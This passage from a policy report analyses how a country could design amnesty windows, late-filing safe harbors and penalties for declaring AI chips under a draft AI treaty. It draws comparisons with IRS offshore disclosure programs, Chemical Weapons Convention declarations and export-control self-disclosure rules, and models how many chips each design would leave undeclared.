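After the last program closed, the IRS kept accepting confessions through an older arrangement, the Voluntary Disclosure Practice, for people who had deliberately broken tax law. The practice covers six years, with a penalty of 75 percent of the tax for the worst year and a further penalty for deliberately unreported foreign accounts. It gives applicants a good chance of avoiding prosecution but no legal right to avoid it, according to *IRS To Cut Penalties In Overhauled Criminal Voluntary Disclosure Program* (2026), an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

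Few taxpayers have used the program. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Voluntary Disclosure Practice Changes* (2026), from an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, reports that the IRS completed 161 cases between September 2018 and August 2024. That is about 27 a year, compared with 600 disclosures in 2017. The comparison is imperfect because a case can take more than a year to complete, and earlier programs had already drawn in the people who were easiest to persuade. Still, the office blames the low use on the size of the penalties and the way the program works, and the IRS has accepted that the terms need to change.

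In December 2025 the agency proposed new terms (IRS 2025). Applicants would pay a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax on each corrected return for six years, instead of 75 percent for one year. They would also pay separate penalties for missing account reports, with everything due within three months of conditional approval. The agency would not recommend prosecuting those who complied fully.

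The proposed rate is lower, but some people would owe more. Someone who evaded $10,000 in tax in each of six years would owe $12,000 in penalties under the proposal (20 percent of $60,000), compared with $7,500 under the existing rule. Someone who evaded $60,000 in a single year would owe the same $12,000, compared with $45,000. Penalties for foreign accounts would be added in both cases. The Taxpayer Advocate Service warned that, for some people, total penalties could approach or exceed those under the existing rule. It also objected that the proposal excludes anyone who cannot pay within three months and gives applicants no right of appeal.

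If a chip law charged a fee for late declaration, some owners would also be unable to pay it. The law could let them pay in chips. An owner who owes $300,000 could surrender 15 chips valued at $20,000 each.

The announcement also gave evaders a reason to wait. Anyone considering a confession in early 2026 knew that the IRS intended to lower the main penalty, and that the new terms would not take effect until six months after it published the final version. In August an official confirmed that penalties would fall. Later in the year Jarod Koopman, the head of the IRS's criminal investigators, said the new program was "extremely close" and would have penalties "a lot less" than the current ones. El Cronista's *IRS changes the rules*, which quotes him, also reports that the IRS aims to resolve cases within 120 days of a complete submission and is considering installment payments. The only reason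 to come forward sooner is the risk that the IRS will open an investigation first. A government that plans to soften a chip amnesty should either do it without notice or apply the new terms to everyone who has already declared.

While planning easier terms for deliberate evaders, the IRS withdrew a concession to people who had made a smaller mistake. Until 1 July 2026, someone who had paid all their tax but forgotten the account report could file it late without a penalty. Mondaq's *IRS Quietly Terminates Long-Standing Offshore Compliance Program* (2026) reports that the agency ended this without a public announcement. Such a person must now prove a good reason for the delay to avoid a penalty.

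That may turn out to be a mistake, given how many people used the IRS's separate route for honest errors. In 2012 the IRS introduced streamlined procedures with no offshore penalty, at first for people with simple returns who owed less than $1,500 in tax a year. It has since widened the procedures, and by March 2018 about 65,000 people had used them, more than had joined all the main programs since 2009. Some of them were probably deliberate evaders who claimed ignorance. A reopened chip window should likewise charge a penalty only to owners who knew about the duty to declare, although officials would have to test some claims of ignorance.

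### A second window for chips

The American experience is most useful for deciding when to reopen. Each time the IRS launched a program between 2003 and 2011, it had a new source of names or was about to get one. A chip inspectorate could likewise reopen the window only when it obtains new records, such as a reseller's invoices, and only for owners those records might identify. It could write to all the reseller's customers, as UBS wrote to its American clients, and give them 30 days to declare.

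A fixed date for a second window would be worse. Owners would know in advance that they had another chance, and the date might arrive before officials had learned anything new. The 2012 program, which had no closing date, drew 5,000 people in its first year, compared with 18,000 in the seven months of the 2011 program. Part of that drop must have come about because fewer people were left to confess.

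A second window should charge owners a higher penalty but keep their immunity intact. The IRS raised its penalty three times and offered protection from prosecution every time. Weaker immunity would discourage smugglers more than other owners from declaring their chips.

The fee for a second window should depend on what owners expect officials to find out in the meantime. For the university with 100 chips, the chips are worth $2.5 million if they stay hidden and $2.0 million if it declares them. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that officials will get the records naming it, in which case it expects a second window, and that otherwise nobody will ever find the chips. After $0.1 million for hiding the chips, waiting is worth an average of $2.15 million before any fee. The university would pay the fee only if the records turned up, so it waits unless the fee is more than $300,000.

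At that price, however, declaring in the second window is worth $1.7 million to the university, the same as hiding was when the chance of discovery was 20 percent. It will pay only if it now thinks discovery is more likely. A letter naming its supplier should persuade it that the risk has risen, but a general announcement to all owners probably would not.

The fee could be much lower if owners feared that inspectors would reach them before the window reopened. If one in five of the universities named in the records lost its chips and paid the $1 million fine before it could declare, waiting would be worth only $1.85 million, and declaring in the first window would be better even if the second had no fee. Inspectors should therefore visit some of the owners in any new set of records before sending letters to the rest, so that other owners see the risk of waiting for a letter.

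Undeclared chips would be easier to move without detection than undeclared money. Some UBS clients transferred their accounts to smaller Swiss banks in 2008, when the American government was pressing UBS for names, and then joined the 2009 program after all. Their transfers left records at UBS, and the IRS could work back through years of bank files. A reseller's invoice becomes less useful every month, because the buyer may sell the server for cash to someone who keeps no records. A chip inspectorate would therefore have to act on new records within weeks, whereas the IRS had sixteen months between the close of its 2009 program and the opening of the next.

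A government would also have less time to reopen a declaration window for chips than for taxes, because a late declaration, unlike a late tax payment, cannot undo the harm. Owners of more than 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run before even a quick second window opened, so a legislature might reasonably refuse to offer them one.

Using declarations to find other owners is harder for a chip inspectorate than it was for the IRS, which used participants' disclosures to pursue banks, advisers and other customers. If the immunity terms protect resellers, or if the form does not ask who sold the chips, the first window will produce fewer leads for the second. Companies' sales records would replace some of those leads, but for smuggled chips the declarations may be the only good source. The law could let officials use a declaration to locate other chips but not to prosecute the people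 who sold or bought them. Prosecutors would lose some cases, but the inspectorate could still use one group's declarations to find the next group of owners.

The comparison with the IRS programs is weakest for smuggled chips. Those programs accepted only people whose hidden money came from legal sources. Participants had broken the law by hiding the money, as a university does if it misses the deadline for declaring chips it bought lawfully. Their behavior is weak evidence of whether a smuggler who stayed away from the first window would come forward at a second. By then he will have seen how the state treated smugglers who came forward the first time on its promise of immunity.

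## Handling declarations that arrive after the deadline

Some owners will come forward when no amnesty period is in effect. A university may find a forgotten rack of servers a year after the treaty takes effect, or a dealer may decide he can no longer keep his undeclared chips secret. The law needs a standing rule for both cases.

### Why a sudden penalty keeps late owners hidden

Before the deadline, the university with 100 chips in the earlier examples would declare if it thought the chance of discovery was at least 11 percent. If it misses the deadline and the law charges every late owner the full $1 million fine, including those who come forward, declaring is worth $1.0 million instead of $2.0 million. The university will then declare only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 40 percent.

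Owners who miss the deadline may become less willing to declare as time passes. An owner who has heard nothing from officials for two years may conclude that they will never find him, and by then he has a longer offense to confess.

Under a safe harbor, owners who declare their chips late pay less than owners whom inspectors catch. The most that an owner such as a university would pay to come forward depends on how likely it thinks inspectors are to find the chips and on the fine for concealment.

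| University's guess at the chance of discovery | Largest late fee it would pay if the fine is $1 million | Largest late fee it would pay if the fine is $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $125,000 | $425,000 |
| 20% | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| 30% | $650,000 | $1,250,000 |

A legislature that wants a substantial late fee therefore has to set a much larger fine for owners who never come forward.

### America's late start on chemical declarations

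The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires member states to declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. GAO told Congress in 2000 that the treaty was the first arms control agreement to directly affect a large part of American industry, with more than 300 companies affected.

The United States missed the deadline for its first industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They were due in July 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, but the government had no law allowing it to demand them from companies until October 1998. The Commerce Department published the detailed rules on 30 December 1999, 975 days after the treaty took effect, and gave companies until 30 March 2000 to file.

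On 8 May 2000, the Commerce Department announced that the US government had submitted information on the 84 sites with the most sensitive chemicals and was still processing an estimated 475 others (Bureau of Industry and Security, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month*, 2000). A later review by the bureau dates the first submission to March. On either date, the submission was more than two and a half years late.

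Other countries bore some of the burden. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, moved some of the American inspections it had scheduled for 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented the extra visits.

MIRI's draft treaty gives states 120 days, so each country would need its domestic law, form and penalties in place before the treaty takes effect. Officials may also process declarations slowly. In the American case, the government had submitted about 15 percent of the sites 39 days after the companies' deadline, whereas the schedule proposed earlier for chips allows 25 days.

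### How Commerce treated late and mistaken filers

Nobody appears to have published a count of the companies that missed the March 2000 deadline, but the change in the number of sites subject to inspection gives a rough idea. In May 2000 the department expected about 559. By February 2006 there were about 620, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first five years. The 60 or so extra sites could be late filers or new plants, or the first estimate may have been too low. Companies that never filed would not appear in either number.

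According to the review, some companies based their declarations on sales when the rules required figures for production, processing or consumption, and had to amend them. This happened most often when staff at a distant head office filled in the form. By 2006 the bureau had submitted about 7,400 declarations and amendments, but the review does not count them separately, and many amendments only recorded a new owner or company name.

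BIS's *Part 719* sets mild penalties for failing to file. The failure is an offense only if it is willful, and the civil penalty is at most $5,000 per violation. A criminal conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. Before formal proceedings, the bureau may send the company a draft of the charges and give it time to settle. The part does not separately reduce penalties for late filers who come forward, but most of them probably don't need a reduction, because a company that did not know about the rule has not willfully broken it. Once the company learns of the rule, further silence presumably becomes willful, so it has a reason to file promptly.

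BIS's public list of penalty cases under these rules, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations*, contains one order, against GEOMET Technologies in March 2011. Nearly everyone may have complied, officials may have corrected problems privately, or they may rarely have looked for violations. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Enforcement*, the bureau had 152 enforcement staff in fiscal 2001, who also had to enforce export controls. The 2006 review describes yearly compliance checks, mostly of documents that companies had already filed, and a plan to extend the bureau's powers over undeclared sites.

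The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has charged companies under its reporting schemes for industrial chemicals. Miles Chemical paid $45,000 for failing to report imports on time, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Announces Settlement*. Haldor Topsoe paid $202,779 for violations that left the agency without accurate information on 13 chemicals. Novamet, a metals company, told the agency in 2010 that it had missed five years of reports on zinc. AI Analytics' copy of the case record, *Novamet Speciality Products Corp. (SB)*, shows a settlement and no penalty, though the entry may be incomplete.

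Chip owners are likely to need more persuading than chemical companies did. A declared chemical plant kept operating where it was, and the companies that inspectors visited reported an average cost of about $24,000. Under the draft treaty, small chip owners would have to move their machines. A $5,000 penalty is a quarter of the value of one chip and would not worry them much.

### Confessing to an export violation today

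When a company discloses that it has exported AI chips illegally, BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* treats the disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty. The disclosure must arrive before the US government has learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry. The company first sends a short notice, then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS treats everything in that account as disclosed on the date of the notice, including violations the notice did not mention.

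The rule has several drawbacks for a smuggler. The full account must give the names and addresses of everyone involved, in the United States or abroad. BIS alone decides how much credit to give and can still refer the case to prosecutors. The regulation expressly creates no enforceable rights. Confessing can also make the goods harder to deal with, because a person who knows that an item was exported illegally commits a further offense by taking certain actions with it without BIS's permission. Returning the item to the United States requires only a notification.

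Many smugglers would not come forward under a chip law that copied this discretion. The smuggler in the earlier example would do so only if he thought his chance of being punished after confessing was 26 percent or less. If he expected confession to halve the sanction, he would accept a chance of up to 52 percent.

BIS treats minor or technical violations more leniently. A company can report them in a short form, combine a quarter's worth in one report, and generally expect a response within 60 days, either a warning letter or a decision to take no action.

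The bureau introduced this fast track in 2022 and at first saw no material change in the number of disclosures, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. The bureau then announced that deliberately hiding a significant violation would increase the penalty. BIS (2024) reported that disclosures of significant violations rose by nearly 30 percent in the year after it announced its policy changes. The threat of a larger penalty may have increased disclosures more than the fast track did, but export rules were also tightening in those years, which gave companies more violations to disclose.

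The Justice Department, which handles criminal cases, offers more to companies that report their own misconduct. In March 2026 it adopted its first self-disclosure policy covering nearly all corporate criminal matters. Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy* (2026) explains that a company can avoid prosecution, fines and an outside monitor if it reports its misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the damage. Aggravating circumstances, such as widespread or egregious misconduct, can disqualify it. The policy covers export controls, where the expected outcome used to be a non-prosecution agreement, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*.

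A company that wants both kinds of leniency has to deal with both departments. Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* explains that possible crimes go to the Justice Department's National Security Division. Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* notes that a disclosure to another agency may still earn credit, but that possibility offers little reassurance to someone risking prison. A chip law should name one office to receive filings and require every agency to recognize them.

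Penalties in recent chip industry cases have varied widely. *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) lists two companies that disclosed, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which paid $500,000, and Teledyne FLIR, which paid $1 million. A company that did not disclose paid about $252.5 million. These few cases can't show how much of the gap is due to disclosure, since the violations may have differed greatly in scale.

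In April 2026 a small California manufacturer received a $1.7 million penalty for selling about $400,000 worth of brushes to two restricted Chinese companies, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The buyers were units of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The manufacturer had not known that such simple goods needed a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* reports that BIS blamed the company's lack of formal compliance procedures. BIS suspended the penalty, which normally means the company pays only if it breaks the terms of the settlement.

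None of these companies was accused of smuggling AI chips. The best-known AI chip case, the Super Micro indictment, came from prosecutors, so there is still no public example of how the government treats an AI chip smuggler who confesses first.

### Conditions for a chip safe harbor

The export rule is a useful starting point, but some of its conditions need to change for chips.

| Condition | Export-control rule | Safe harbor for chips |
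|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before any federal agency has learned of the violation and opened an inquiry | Before the national authority or the inspectorate has opened a file on the owner or the site |
| First notice | As soon as possible after discovery | Address and approximate number of chips, on the day the owner decides to file |
| Full account | Within 180 days | Complete list of chips within 20 days |
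| Records | Keep all relevant documents | Keep purchase papers and computing logs |
| Inspection | Not a condition | Within 10 days of the notice, with the chips switched off until then |
| Cost to the owner | Reduced penalty, at the agency's discretion | Published fee that rises each day |
| Repeat use | Past conduct may count against the company | Once for deliberate concealment |

Owners need a timing test they can understand. A late declaration should count if officials receive it before the date they open a file on the owner, and they should have to record that date. If an old invoice in a government database were enough to disqualify owners, they could never be sure they qualified. The test should also ignore what foreign intelligence services know, because owners could not find that out and no service would want to prove it in court.

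The Justice Department's policy also gives a company 120 days to disclose after a whistleblower reports internally, according to JD Supra's *One Policy For All*. A chip law could shorten this window to 20 days, since a cluster can do a lot of training in four months.

Under the export rule, a disclosure counts as a company's only if senior managers knew of it and authorized it. A chip law could keep that condition for companies, as long as the immunity for individual employees also covers a purchasing manager who reports hidden servers without his employer's knowledge.

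Compiling the full list of chips takes less time than an export investigation, which may cover five years of shipments. In the 180 days that exporters get, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's prohibited level of training 15 times.

An owner who declares chips late should have to preserve their computing logs from the day he files notice, because inspectors can use them to check whether a prohibited training run happened. He should lose the safe harbor's protection if he deletes them. If he deleted them before filing, inspectors would have to rely on power bills and employees' accounts. The safe harbor should not protect anyone who ran prohibited training. Some of those owners will hide as a result, but otherwise a company could finish a prohibited run and then gain protection by declaring its chips late.

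Access for inspectors should be a strict condition. Under the chemical rules, refusing to admit inspectors is a more serious violation than failing to file, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per day. A hospital that cannot switch off its servers should be able to ask for an immediate visit.

The late fee could start at zero and rise by $30 per chip per day, about what a chip earned in the earlier examples. An owner of 100 chips who files a day late would then pay $3,000, so just missing the deadline would not bring a sudden large penalty. After 100 days the fee would reach $300,000 and should stop rising, because that is the most the university would pay if it expected a 20 percent chance of discovery and a $1 million fine. If it expected a 15 percent chance, it would no longer be willing to file after about six weeks. Raising the fine for concealment to $3 million would extend that to about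 140 days.

A bar on repeat use of the safe harbor stops a company from hiding each new batch of chips and declaring it only when it fears being caught. The bar must also cover the people who control the company, or they will set up a new one. The Justice Department has moved in a similar direction by looking more broadly at past offenses, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The drawback is that an owner who has already used the safe harbor faces the full penalty for another late declaration. That is acceptable for someone who deliberately hid chips twice, but not for a university that finds another forgotten server.

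### Innocent late filers

An owner who made an honest mistake should pay no fee and should not use up his one chance to declare late. The law could give him 30 days from the day he learned of the chips or of the duty to declare them. A letter from officials would also start the 30 days, even if he left it unopened.

**Found or inherited chips** can turn up when a company buys a competitor, an heir clears out an office or a bankruptcy trustee opens a storage unit. The finder must be able to hold the chips lawfully while reporting them. American rules on the most dangerous chemicals, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, have a similar exception for an "otherwise non-culpable person" trying to seize or destroy the chemical in an emergency.

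The 30 days a finder has to declare chips should not excuse whoever hid them. Otherwise a smuggler could sell the chips to a friend, who could then claim to have just found them. Officials should ask for the sale or inheritance papers, and treat a buyer connected to the seller as having owned the chips all along.

The threshold in MIRI's draft is easy to misread because the 16-H100 limit applies to memory as well as computing capacity. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the newer H200 has 141, so ten H200s would exceed the memory of 16 H100s. A laboratory that only counted its chips would think it was well below the limit.

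Chemical companies were also unsure what they had to declare, and by 2006 BIS had answered 338 requests for help deciding whether a chemical was covered. A chip authority should offer the same service and treat its answers as binding. An owner who asks before the deadline should not be penalized for missing it while waiting for an answer.

Joining clusters can create a duty to declare. Two laboratories with ten H100s each have nothing to declare until they move into the same building or connect their machines by a fast network. An owner who plans such a change can give notice beforehand. The American chemical rules require an amended declaration 200 days before a planned change to certain declared facilities, but 14 days would be enough for chips and would match the notice the draft treaty requires for transfers. If a network engineer joins the clusters without telling anyone, the 30 days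 should start on the day the institution finds out.

Corrections to an earlier filing should be routine, because owners who fear a penalty for each mistake will leave the mistakes in place. Officials could let owners report mistyped serial numbers and similar errors together once a quarter, as BIS allows for minor violations. They could prevent other errors by requiring someone at the site to sign the form, because head offices had trouble with chemical declarations.

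A correction that adds chips to a declaration should carry no penalty if the owner had a plausible reason to miss them, such as a server in a repair shop. Before accepting a correction that removes chips, inspectors should check the site and the purchase records, because an owner who claims never to have had the chips may have sold them to someone who hasn't declared them. Penalty-free corrections should end once an inspector announces a visit. Otherwise, an owner could leave chips off the list and add them only when an inspection is coming.

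### Whether owners would stop filing on time

If owners can always declare late, some will see no reason to file on time. This objection concerns owners who know about the rule and are considering hiding their chips, since the option to declare late would not change the behavior of owners unaware of the rule.

For them, the safe harbor is valuable only if they can use it before officials open a file on them. Suppose the university again faces a 20 percent chance of discovery, a $1 million fine and a late fee of $300,000. If it always got a warning in time to confess, hiding would be worth $2.24 million on average, more than the $2.0 million from declaring on time. If it never got a warning, hiding would be worth $1.7 million, the same as with no safe harbor. It would hide if it thought its chance of being warned was above about 56 percent. With a $3 million fine and a $700,000 fee, that threshold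 rises to about 81 percent.

The objection is therefore strongest where news travels fast, for example among the customers of a dealer the police have just arrested. Officials can reduce the problem by opening files on all of a dealer's customers before arresting him, then deciding which ones to invite by letter to declare their chips. They should also avoid announcing which companies' records they have.

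Export controls offer some evidence that accepting late declarations need not stop companies from declaring on time. The United States has had a self-disclosure rule since at least 1996, and companies still apply for licenses. But they also have other reasons to apply, because a licensed shipment is easier to insure, finance and repeat. Nobody knows how many exporters broke the rules because they expected to be able to disclose the violation later.

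A government could also abuse the safe harbor. If another country's intelligence service found a secret cluster, the host government could have the owner file a late declaration and present the concealment as an oversight. A safe harbor in domestic law should protect the owner without excusing the state for its incomplete register. Each late declaration should go to the inspectorate with its date, the number of chips and the reason for the delay, so that treaty partners can see whether one country has an unusual number of late declarations.

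Late declarations have already caused problems under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 2006, nearly nine years after it took effect, 15 percent of members still had not submitted an initial declaration. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) complained that missing and incomplete declarations put compliant countries at a competitive disadvantage, because inspectors could choose only from declared plants.

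## Three amnesty designs compared on the same stock of chips

A legislature has to choose the immunity terms, the window, the price and the rule for late filers together, and each choice affects some owners more than others. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these choices combine. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents ("chips" below), all in clusters large enough to require declaration.

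| Holder | Chips | Share of chips | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operators | 900,000 | 90% | 30 |
| Small firms and universities | 70,000 | 7% | 700 |
| Resellers | 20,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Holders of already unlawful chips | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

The legislature is considering three designs:

- **The 30-day design** gives immunity to individuals only and pays nothing, much like the American machine-gun amnesty of 1968.
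- **The 120-day design** protects companies as well and pays the market price for surrendered chips.
- **The staged design** sets earlier deadlines for larger owners and closes on day 75. It accepts a short notice first and the full list later, protects companies, and pays a price that falls during the window. Afterward, a safe harbor covers owners who come forward before officials open a file on them.

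All three designs have the same penalties and inspections, and all assume that the declaration form is ready on the first day. That is generous, since Britain's company registry took 109 working days, about five months, to build a register of the foreign companies that own British property (Companies House, *Register of Overseas Entities*, 2023). MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 calendar days for everything. The 120-day design would also leave officials no time to check the declarations before submitting the country's register.

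### Where the response rates come from

The comparison needs a response rate for each group, meaning the share of its chips that owners declare. Nobody has tried any of these designs on chips, so some rates come from other kinds of declaration and the rest are guesses.

For **small firms and universities**, the best evidence comes from two recent duties on companies. One is a European Union law that requires data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use and related figures. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 sites, or 35 percent, reported in the first round. Germany reached 73 percent, and six countries had no usable reports. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres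 in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report. This comparison uses 35 percent as the declaration rate for the 30-day design, which carries a penalty but gives owners much less time than the EU law did.

The British property register gave foreign companies six months, until 31 January 2023, to name their true owners, and those that missed the deadline could not sell their property. According to the Sovereign Group's *40% of UK Overseas Entities have failed to register their beneficial ownership*, 19,510 of 32,440 companies (60 percent) registered in time. Hollinrake (2023), a British minister, counted about 19,665 registrations and another 5,054 pending applications in *2023 Statement on Register of Overseas Entities*. Including the pending applications raises the rate to 76 percent.

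This comparison assumes a declaration rate of 60 percent for the 120-day design and 76 percent for the staged design, on the theory that the staged design's short notice would catch owners who had started but not finished declaring. The theory is shaky because some of the pending British applications may have been complete and waiting for an official. Both rates may also be too high for chips, because the British registry had the companies' addresses and sent out 57,000 letters, some of them duplicates, and because owners can't move a building to avoid a register, as they can with chips.

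There is no observed declaration rate for **large operators**. New Zealand's police accounted for 95 percent of the guns they had on record, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know already where the large data centers are. The guess here is a rate of 99 percent, or 98 percent under the 30-day design, which gives companies no immunity.

The 20, 50 and 60 percent rates for **resellers** are guesses too. Even the estimated size of this group could be badly wrong, as Canada's estimate for gun dealers was.

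Three earlier results are close to 10 percent: the reported estimate of the share of machine guns declared in 1968, the share of Dominican debtors who disclosed unknown debts, and the share of American offshore wealth revealed in 2009. The estimated declaration rate for already unlawful chips is therefore 10 percent under the 120-day and staged designs, and 5 percent under the 30-day design because it does not protect companies.

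The staged design also needs declaration rates for the point two years after the deadline, when the safe harbor has had time to work. The guesses used here are 99.5 percent for large operators, 85 percent for small firms and universities, 65 percent for resellers and 20 percent for unlawful chips. The rate for unlawful chips is double the rate at the deadline. Late declarations grew more in the IRS's offshore programs, where nearly three-quarters of the people who joined from 2009 came after the first program closed, but their money came from legal sources, so they probably had less to fear from coming forward than holders of unlawful chips would.

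### Completeness by type of holder

| Holder | 30-day design | 120-day design | Staged design, at the deadline | Staged design, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large operators | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Small firms and universities | 35% | 60% | 76% | 85% |
| Resellers | 20% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Already unlawful chips | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **All holders** | **91.1%** | **94.4%** | **95.7%** | **97.0%** |
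| All except large operators | 29.0% | 53.0% | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| Chips still undeclared | 89,000 | 56,000 | 42,800 | 30,000 |

The overall rate reflects little of the difference between the designs. It rises by 6 points from the first column to the last, while the rate for everyone except large operators rises by more than 45 points.

Most of the staged design's lead over the 120-day design at the deadline comes from the pending British applications. If small firms and universities responded at a 60 percent rate under both designs, the staged design would leave 54,000 chips undeclared instead of 42,800. That is only slightly fewer than the 56,000 under the 120-day design, so the staged design's advantage would depend on the safe harbor.

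### What 97 percent leaves hidden

Even a rate of 97 percent leaves 30,000 chips undeclared, enough for 1,875 clusters of 16, each just small enough to escape declaration. The draft agreement bans splitting clusters this way, but an inspector who found 16 chips in a room would have trouble proving that they came from a larger set.

The draft assumes that 16 H100s need two years to reach the prohibited level of training. At that rate, the 30,000 chips left hidden under the best design would need about nine hours if perfectly networked, and the 89,000 left under the 30-day design would need about three hours. The best design therefore leaves two-thirds fewer chips hidden than the 30-day design but makes a pooled run only six hours longer. For a pooled run to take a year, no more than 32 chips could stay hidden, which means a completeness rate of 99.997 percent. No amnesty will achieve that,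 so inspectors also have to keep hidden chips from being combined.

Private owners would find it hard to combine their hidden chips. If hidden chips are spread evenly, the 30,000 belong partly to 220 small firms, resellers and smugglers, who would have to find each other, agree to cooperate and connect their machines over slower links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that inspections become less useful as training spreads over smaller clusters, but that a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom could report it. If each of the 220 owners had even a 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure would be 89 percent.

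A government could manage it more easily. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips each and train across them. Six such clusters would hold all 30,000 chips.

Two countries where 97 percent of chips are declared can therefore pose different risks. In one, the hidden chips are scattered as in the table. In the other, every small owner has declared, but one operator has left out a single site with 30,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, unless someone is deliberately hiding them. One image classifier they cite found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The single large site could be used for training immediately, but it would also be fairly easy to find.

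A cluster of 100 chips is much harder to find because it fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary cooling equipment. On its own, though, it would need about four months to reach the prohibited level.

The worst case is between these sizes. After two years of the staged design, large operators still have 4,500 undeclared chips. If one company kept all of them at one site, the site would draw about 4.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, and the company could reach the prohibited level in about two and a half days. Inspectors should probably look for those 4,500 before the 8,000 unlawful chips, which 80 holders keep in clusters of 100 each.

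The table also supports the argument that an amnesty helps the police. Unlawful chips make up 11 percent of the chips still hidden under the 30-day design and 27 percent of those still hidden after two years of the staged design. An investigator who finds a hidden cluster under the staged design is therefore more than twice as likely to have found a smuggler.

### Changing one choice at a time

The next table shows how many more chips would stay undeclared two years after the deadline if the staged design were changed one feature at a time.

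| Change | Large operators | Small firms and universities | Resellers | Unlawful chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window closes after 30 days | 0 | 19,200 | 2,000 | 400 | 21,600 |
| Immunity covers individuals only | 9,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| There is no safe harbor | 4,500 | 6,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12,800 |
| The state pays nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 11,500 |

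**Small firms and universities** lose most from a short window. The figure of 19,200 uses the earlier estimate that a 30-day window would have cut Canada's declarations to 64 percent of the actual total, and assumes that as many late owners use the safe harbor as before. Immunity for earlier offenses does not affect this group, because its members bought their chips lawfully.

Large operators and resellers lose most if immunity covers only individuals. The table's figures for large operators rest on a guess that 1 percent of their chips have a doubtful history and that the owners would leave these out of their declarations. That 1 percent is 9,000 chips, almost as many as all the unlawful chips in the country, which weakens the argument that the state gets little from granting immunity to companies that will declare anyway.

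Payment matters most to small firms and resellers. Scher and colleagues similarly rate compensation as very useful for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, and less useful for larger ones. The loss among small firms is only a tenth of their chips because many would probably register without being paid, as gun owners in New South Wales did.

The full staged design brings in only 2,000 **unlawful chips**, and no change to it loses more than 1,000 of them. In the table, payment matters less to smugglers than immunity, as the single-owner formula suggests for a smuggler who fears prosecution. Even if every smuggler declared, the overall rate would rise by only 0.8 points, so that rate is almost useless for judging how well an amnesty works on them.

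Enforcement matters more than any of these choices, because all three designs assume that owners expect a penalty. German data centers responded to the European reporting rule at a rate of 73 percent. If large operators declared their chips at that rate under a rule without a penalty, 243,000 of their chips would go undeclared, eight times as many as the staged design leaves hidden in total. The comparison is rough because the European figure counts sites, not chips, and leaves out some German reports that arrived too late.

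The European results also show a problem with requiring a building's operator to declare the chips inside it. More than half of the sites that reported were colocation centers, which rent space and power to clients who bring their own servers. According to the European Commission's assessment, their operators may not have their clients' data or may have promised to keep it confidential. A chip law would have to require tenants to give the operator a list of their chips, even if a contract forbids it.

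### Different countries and uncertain totals

The 90 percent share for large operators may be too high. Epoch AI's figure for the world's five largest owners is 71 percent, though other large cloud companies would add to that. If large operators had only 71 percent of this country's chips, and the other groups grew in proportion, the staged design would reach 92 percent after two years and the 30-day design 78 percent.

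On Epoch AI's central estimates, about 35 percent of China's capacity is smuggled. With that share of unlawful chips and the same response rates, the 30-day design would reach 62 percent and the staged design 71 percent after two years. Smugglers' willingness to come forward would then affect the results more than any other factor, though it hardly affects the original example.

The government in this example knows the true total, which a real government would not. If officials thought the country had 950,000 chips, they would report an overall rate of 102 percent for the staged design, and if they thought it had 1,050,000, they would report 92 percent. An error of 5 percent either way is larger than the gap between the staged and 120-day designs at the deadline, so officials could not tell from the overall rate which design worked better. Errors of this size are likely. Koopmanschap and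 Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million chips, also 5 percent, cannot be traced to any owner.

Paying the market price could raise the overall completeness rate without uncovering any hidden chips. If smugglers brought in 5,000 chips to sell to the state under the 120-day design, declarations would rise by 5,000, and completeness measured against the original estimate would appear to improve by half a percentage point.

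Declarations can also be inaccurate. In its assessment, the European Commission judged the figures from only 77 percent of the reporting sites to be reliable. The example counts every declaration as accurate, so it overstates how much of the declared data inspectors could safely use on the first day.

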